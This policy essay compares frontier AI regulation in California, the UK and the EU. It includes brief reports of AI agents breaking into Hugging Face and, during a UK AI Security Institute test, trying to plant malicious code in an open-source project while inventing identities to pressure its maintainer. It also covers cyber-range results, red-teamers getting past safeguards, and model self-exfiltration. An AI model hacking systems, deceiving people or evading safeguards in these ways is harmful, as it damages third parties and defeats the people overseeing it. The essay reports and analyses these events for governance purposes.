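SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its requirements in a July 2025 analysis of the bill that replaced it. Before training, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not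 have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat offence. For the least expensive model covered, that is about $10 million and $30 million.

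The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have created a permanent state body for frontier AI, the Board of Frontier Models. Under the bill, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

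Regulating models based on their actual risk would have required a body with people who could test them, and California had none. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also blocked the proposed board that might have become one.

### What the experts recommended

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who heads the Carnegie Endowment. They and about 20 other scholars published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and finished on 17 June.

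Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. Their "trust but verify" approach was to use what developers know about their own models while making sure that others can check it. They cited an index of 14 developers' openness in 2024, in which the average score was 31% for openness about how companies reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. They pointed out that tobacco and oil companies had kept important research to themselves while governments were deciding what to do.

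They also supplied some of the evidence that Newsom had asked for. Since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and companies' own reports showed that models were getting close to being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments can act on modelling and adversarial tests before anyone has observed the harm, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

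Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, which until then had dealt mostly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by his office, credits the working group's recommendations for the new provisions. The legislature cut the bill back before passing it.

| Experts' recommendation | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
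|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their safety practices | Publish a detailed safety protocol | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outsiders assess the risks | Yearly audits from 2030 | Companies disclose how they use outside assessors; no audits |
| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
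| Reports of harmful incidents | To the attorney general within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Thresholds that officials can update | Attorney general updates them by regulation | Department of Technology advises, legislature decides |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | None | None |

Both versions of SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its requirement for a shutdown capability, its board, and its checks on cluster customers. The experts hadn't asked for any of these.

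### Advice or political cover

The experts influenced the content of SB 53. The transparency rules entered the bill within weeks of their report, and the Assembly committee added the audits to carry out their advice on outside assessment. The statute's opening findings also cite the report.

But their advice was dropped after industry opposed it. In its second analysis, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it and the state's Chamber of Commerce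 wanted further changes.

Newsom's conduct is the best evidence that the report also gave him political cover. SB 53 uses the same $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold as SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. It applies the heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it concentrates on the biggest developers even more than SB 1047 did. Like SB 1047, it doesn't consider where people use a model. His main stated objection to SB 1047 therefore applied at least as well to the bill he signed. But SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies, and he could now cite a report by respected scientists to support that approach.

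The experts probably had the most influence over California's choice of a disclosure-based law, while legislators and lobbyists settled how strong it would be. It is less clear whether Newsom would have signed a similar bill without the experts.

### How the law handles uncertainty

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, sets two thresholds. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations is a "frontier developer". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. It excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

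Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It must report critical incidents and publish a short report on facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A richer company whose model took only $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations has none of these duties, however dangerous the model is. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may one day need another law.

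The law leaves most technical decisions to large developers. Each must publish a framework explaining how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, limits the risk and protects its model weights, including when it uses a model only internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. The state sets no standard that models must pass, so a company can change its tests as models improve without a new statute, provided it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

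The law's weakness is that a developer can comply by promising very little in its own framework. If it breaks that framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company in this group. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first offence was ten times as high even for the smallest covered model.

SB 53's protection for employees is narrower than the protection the experts discussed, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had weakened the safeguards. An ordinary engineer can still report a breach of a published framework, because the breach is now a violation of law and the statute preserves every employee's existing right to report violations. But an engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule does not get the special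 protection that SB 53 gives safety staff.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main test came in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law didn't cover the attack and that Wiener thought it was a mistake to narrow his bill.

This is because the signed law requires a company to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts when it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that exposes data and takes another company a few weeks to repair is far below those thresholds. The law also covers models that deceive their developer, but it requires evidence that the risk of catastrophe has materially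 increased, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception.

The July 2025 version would have included loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", so it might well have covered the attack if the cost to Hugging Face counted as such damage.

Experts share some responsibility for SB 53's narrow list of reportable harms. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow list, because reporting systems in other fields had collected so many trivial reports that officials missed the important ones. They also advised reviewing the list often and letting an agency widen it. The legislature followed only the first recommendation. The yearly review in SB 53 covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of an incident, and no agency can change any of these definitions by regulation.

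The California Department of Technology, which normally approves and oversees the state government's computer projects, is responsible for that review. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Any change then needs another bill. The department can draw on academics and companies, but the working group's members had already returned to their universities, and SB 53 created nothing to replace them.

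Outsiders can't yet judge how well incident reporting works, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised totals until 2027. The law's effects also depend heavily on how agencies apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study whose co-authors include Cuéllar and Singer from the original group, presents the agencies' choices as important for AI governance well beyond California.

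### How foreseeable it was

| Stage | Date | Days after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' draft | 18 March 2025 | 170 |
| Experts' final report | 17 June 2025 | 261 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 365 |
| SB 53 takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 459 |

The expert report took up well over half of the time it took for the law to become binding. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead, the law took 1,128 days to come into force, compared with 258 days for China's generative AI measures, which needed no vote.

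SB 53 was easy for companies to prepare for. According to the statute's findings, leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of the law made existing practices mandatory. It took effect 94 days after it was signed. But legislators amended the bill as late as 5 September, and the Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Contractors and audit firms that had planned around the July text lost their roles in the law within about a week.

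### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how all three laws address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates a frontier AI office within the state's financial regulator, so New York will have some permanent staff working on the subject. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that bills in both New York and Illinois would have required yearly outside audits, the provision that California dropped.

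### Washington's attempts to take over

Three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, generally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and the task force's lawsuits would succeed only if judges agreed. Companies therefore still had the same legal duties, but were less confident that those duties would last.

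On 4 June 2026, two days after the president's order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but would leave states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards.

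The draft borrows heavily from California's SB 53. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, also requires published frameworks, and defines catastrophic risk the same way, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its penalties are tougher, at up to $1 million a day. A developer that ignored a requirement for 30 days could owe $30 million under the draft, but perhaps only $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the lapse as one violation.

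The three-year limit would make long-term planning harder. If the draft became law in July 2027, it would block state rules on development until July 2030. Companies would then face whatever rules the states had ready, unless Congress extended the ban. A firm building a data centre with a ten-year life could foresee the rules for only the first three years.

In September, senators were drafting a more ambitious plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government stop the release of unsafe models, though a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat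 Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which Congress would have to settle before the power to block releases could have much effect.

The November elections didn't settle the dispute, which now passes to the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. As of December, nobody had formally introduced the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 remains in force. It partly addresses the dispute by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, which companies can then follow instead.

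### Early rules or a patchwork

Supporters of state laws point out that Congress has been slow. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. The history of SB 53 supports his case, because California had a binding law before either federal draft appeared, and the House negotiators could copy definitions that a legislature had already debated. A state can also find out where a rule fails, as California did with its definition of an incident, while the mistake affects only one jurisdiction.

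The opposing concern is that a developer sells one model to the whole country and can't easily build a different one for each state. Bommasani and colleagues urged states to align their rules for this reason. So far the conflict is limited, because a company can usually satisfy several disclosure laws by meeting the strictest. For instance, a company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. The extra cost is mostly for lawyers and paperwork, and is small for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

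Rules on development itself would be harder to combine. On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new session, legislators introduced several much stronger bills. In *RTFB*, a commentary that supports both bills it examines, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27 would limit the share of computing companies can devote to AI research and development, delay their use of new models for that work, and might cap how fast capabilities advance. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also joined a state senator in proposing AI "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

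A developer can't slow its research in California and continue at full speed elsewhere without moving the work, so a law like SB 27 would in practice set national policy. That strengthens the argument for a federal decision, though it doesn't make one more likely. Companies can't predict what California will do either, because Newsom leaves office in January and his successor will decide whether to sign the bills.

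## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the long-promised AI bill

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models before their release since early 2024, but in December 2026 the country had no law on frontier models, and ministers had not published the bill they promised in 2024. California, by contrast, passed a frontier AI law without creating a permanent body of testers.

### From taskforce to institute

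In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled them saying that the pace of AI's progress surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that year. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, he announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

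The UK government intended to learn what AI models could do before making law about them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers said this understanding would "then inform our regulatory framework".

The institute grew quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024, and that the technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024. By October 2026 the institute had over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. These experts come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

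Staff below senior leadership at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The government has put £360 million into the institute. CAISI, the American testing centre, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same period.

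Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", so many probably don't plan to stay. Some of their knowledge remains when they leave, because the institute has built its methods into software such as Inspect, a testing platform that other evaluators can also use.

Gailmard and Patty's theory predicts that a body with no say over policy will struggle to keep its experts. The institute has kept growing for three years despite having no formal power. Early access to models may be part of the attraction for experts, and so may informal influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister.

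The institute has almost no power over AI companies. It can't require them to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault, and they don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

### Six days to a finding on Mythos

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model.

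The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one kind, "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence, so the institute's staff also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take full control of a simulated company network, starting with reconnaissance. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). It completed all 32 steps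 in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

| Findings published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| 13 May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
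| 13 May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time. The success on Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

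The ranges behind the institute's April results had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that nobody could yet say whether it could beat a well-defended one. It also said it would need harder tests.

Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Luck is unlikely to explain twelve successes out of twelve, since a model that succeeded three times in four would do that only about 3% of the time. But the testers had switched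 off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

These results support the prediction that bodies with their own testers produce assessments sooner. The US government had CAISI and the NSA, but it published no test of Mythos in the 56 days before the president signed his order.

### Access by agreement

The AI Security Institute's work depends on companies' goodwill. The institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. The institute signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026.

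In September 2026 the arrangement broke down for some weeks. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Mythos 5.1. A fortnight later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had checked them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

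On 12 October Narayan announced that, after talks with Washington, Britain would keep its early access to AI models. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (interview as reported in Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

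A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain wouldn't have applied to it yet.

### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the promise in softer terms. By early 2025 ministers had told a Commons committee that AI-specific legislation was required. They said they would "shortly" publish a consultation and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

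In February 2025 the Guardian reported that an AI bill due before the previous Christmas would not appear until at least the summer, because ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Ministers now wanted a larger bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The short bill they had set aside would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing.

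By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and AI agents had begun breaking into real systems. Asked about regulation, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon after, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan also missed the main problem, which is that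 Britain is exposed to models that companies build elsewhere.

On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government's measures that day relied on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in progress and protects services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) commits ministers to "explore" changing that bill and the rules around it so that they cover autonomous systems that escape human control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

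Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment.

Ministers gave their clearest answer on 6 December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law in a BBC interview. He said that no country could pass one alone, and that the danger was taking a legal step and having "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed making independent pre-release testing a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). By then, 872 days after the King's Speech, the government had published neither a draft bill nor the consultation it had promised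 "shortly".

A company that began preparing for compulsory testing in 2024 would have spent over two years getting ready for a requirement that ministers then disowned, and it would have lost nothing by ignoring their promise.

### Why the bill stalled

One possible explanation, that good evaluation made a law seem less urgent, fits the timing badly. The institute was already testing models when Labour promised the bill, and its findings in 2026 made the risks look more serious. When ministers gave their reasons publicly, they did not say that testing had made legislation unnecessary. Some people do make this argument, since Ritchie rebuts it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

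Fear of losing companies and annoying Washington is a much better supported explanation for the delay. It appears in 2025 press reports, which relied on unnamed sources, and in Reynolds' own words in 2026. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could make the institute lose its early access to American models. The institute's evaluation work may therefore have delayed the law after all, by giving ministers valuable access that they could lose.

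It is less clear whether the fear is justified. The White House interrupted the institute's access even though Britain had no frontier law. But Britain regained access within weeks, which might have been harder with a bill before Parliament. The European Union, which has a law, got access to Mythos later than Britain, though the institute's experience could also explain that. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. How much that would achieve depends on whether developers would rather comply or leave, which nobody has tested.

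The third explanation is that ministers thought existing regulators could cope. The previous government had relied on these regulators, giving them five broad principles to apply in their own fields. In 2024 a Commons committee questioned whether they had the capacity to do this, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had only just taken on extensive new powers over online safety. In its reply to the committee, Labour kept this approach for the use of AI in particular industries but promised a separate law for the developers of the most powerful models, as Radmore describes in *Government responds on governance of AI*. Confidence in sector regulators therefore can't explain why that law stalled.

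It may help explain why ministers turned to the cyber bill instead of the promised AI bill. Under the cyber bill, a regulator might require a hospital to report that an AI agent had shut down its network, but would have no obvious way to make the agent's American developer submit the next version for testing.

The plan to add copyright to the bill probably caused some of the delay too. It tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a dispute between technology companies and the creative industries that could not be settled quickly.

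### Keeping the tester apart from the regulator

There are good reasons not to give the institute powers of its own. Suppose its staff discover, a week before a model's release, that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. If the staff can only advise, the developer's engineers have good reason to help them reproduce the problem and fix it. If the same finding could lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers would want to control what the testers saw.

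Separation also lets the testers publish early and admit mistakes. The head start on Zero Energy was embarrassing in a blog post, but if the testers had the power to block models, a company could have used it in court to challenge an order. How much risk the public should accept is a political decision, and Byrne's committee wants it made by a government that answers to Parliament and takes advice from researchers.

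These arguments support having two bodies. In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, can ground the fleet. For frontier AI, Britain has the AI Security Institute but no such regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate about whether to create one soon or wait until safety standards mature, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. It also calls for a clear government timetable for any later bill, which would have made the delays easier to plan around.

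Without a second body, the gap between expertise and authority remains. Ritchie objects that the institute can neither compel a company to take part nor act on a serious risk if it finds one. These limits matter most when a company disagrees with the institute's finding.

### Decisions that changed

The institute's best-documented effect is on developers' safeguards. In a test reported in May 2026, its red team took about six hours to get what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips. The institute passes such findings to the companies, and the team's leader, Xander Davies, told the New York Times that the companies try to fix the fault and report back. It is harder to judge how often the fixes work. The institute tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June, but Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days.

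The Mythos findings led ministers to write an open letter telling company boards to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, though the letter mostly repeated earlier calls. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

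The institute has also changed its own practice. During a routine cyber test in late July, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute disclosed the incident within about a week and had tightened the security of its tests by October.

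Releases that the institute's findings stopped or delayed are much harder to find. Anthropic had decided to hold Mythos back before the institute published anything. The findings did not change ministers' position on legislation either. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing five days after the Zero Energy results came out. However, the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so it may have changed some release decisions without the public knowing.

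## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has the kind of binding law on frontier models that British ministers decided against. Its AI Act sets a date for each group of duties, and so far the dates for general-purpose models have not changed. But when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the text didn't mention such models.

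### A late addition

The proposal worked like product-safety law, with duties that depended on what an AI system was for. Its levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page still describes, range from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs, to uses with little or no risk. A company that sells CV-sorting software can find its level in the text, but one that sells a model able to sort CVs, write poems and find software flaws can't, because the level depends on what its customers do with the model.

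Governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council (where member states negotiate EU laws), circulated a draft that mostly excluded general-purpose systems. But the Council's position of 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, would have subjected general-purpose systems to some of the duties for high-risk systems once the Commission had worked out how to apply them. In June 2023 the European Parliament added separate duties for developers of "foundation models".

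In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American developers. Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. They kept binding duties, applied the heaviest ones only to the most capable models, and left the details to a code of practice.

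| Stage | Date | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| Code of practice appears | 10 July 2025 | 953 |
| Duties for new models begin | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |

China's generative AI measures took effect 258 days after ChatGPT's release, and California's SB 53 took effect after 1,128. The European duties began before California's, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

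Europe might have taken even longer without a bill already in progress. China's regulator also built on earlier work, but its registry suited chatbots fairly well, whereas European lawmakers had to add a new chapter to a law designed around particular uses.

### The threshold and its exceptions

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and does not pose "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

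The EU had no dedicated body for testing frontier models when negotiators decided which ones belonged in the second group. They chose a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, which could be applied without testing the model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. A developer that plans a run of $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

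The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes itself under powers in the statute. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. In California, by comparison, the legislature must pass another bill to change the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the model's test results, size, training data quality and number of users. The Act presumes a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model.

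Suppose a start-up trains a model with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the model becomes very good at breaking into networks when it has hours to reason. Ansari warns that a compute threshold will miss this kind of model. The Commission could designate it based on test results, and the start-up could ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. This power makes the rule harder to evade, but developers below the threshold can't be sure of staying outside the stricter regime.

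A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a decision. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or belongs in the systemic-risk group, it can send a "qualified alert" with its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may demand documents, test the model or designate it. The panel can't compel any of this, though a written alert is harder to ignore than ordinary advice. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

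### How experts wrote the code

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers left those questions to the code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025.

The AI Office organised the work and gave the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers, copyright holders and campaigners, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

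The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, 69 days late. The Commission said the delay was because participants had asked for longer consultations. The timetable was probably unrealistic anyway, since the first full meeting took place on 30 September 2024, which left seven months to write rules for a field with few settled methods. The US government sent the Commission objections to the code in April 2025. These may have added to the delay but can't have started it, because the third draft had already been several weeks late.

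The experts' discretion had limits, much as in the delegation models described earlier. The Commission and the member states had to judge the code adequate, which they did on 1 August, a day before the duties began. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Under the Act, providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support a law, brings a formal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for these models. Martino Lena (2026) therefore slightly overstates the code's legal effect in *How the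 EU AI Office Can See the Choices* by describing it as creating a presumption of compliance.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company first writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, using measurable capabilities where possible, and states which tiers it will accept.

The company then lists the risks of each model and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's statement at the start of enforcement, quoted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), also included threats to fundamental rights. The code requires companies to look for such risks but not to analyse them in depth for every model.

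The company tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It reports all of this to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, though in some cases it gets a short extension.

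The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement.

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

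California's law didn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. The European list has no such condition for cybersecurity breaches.

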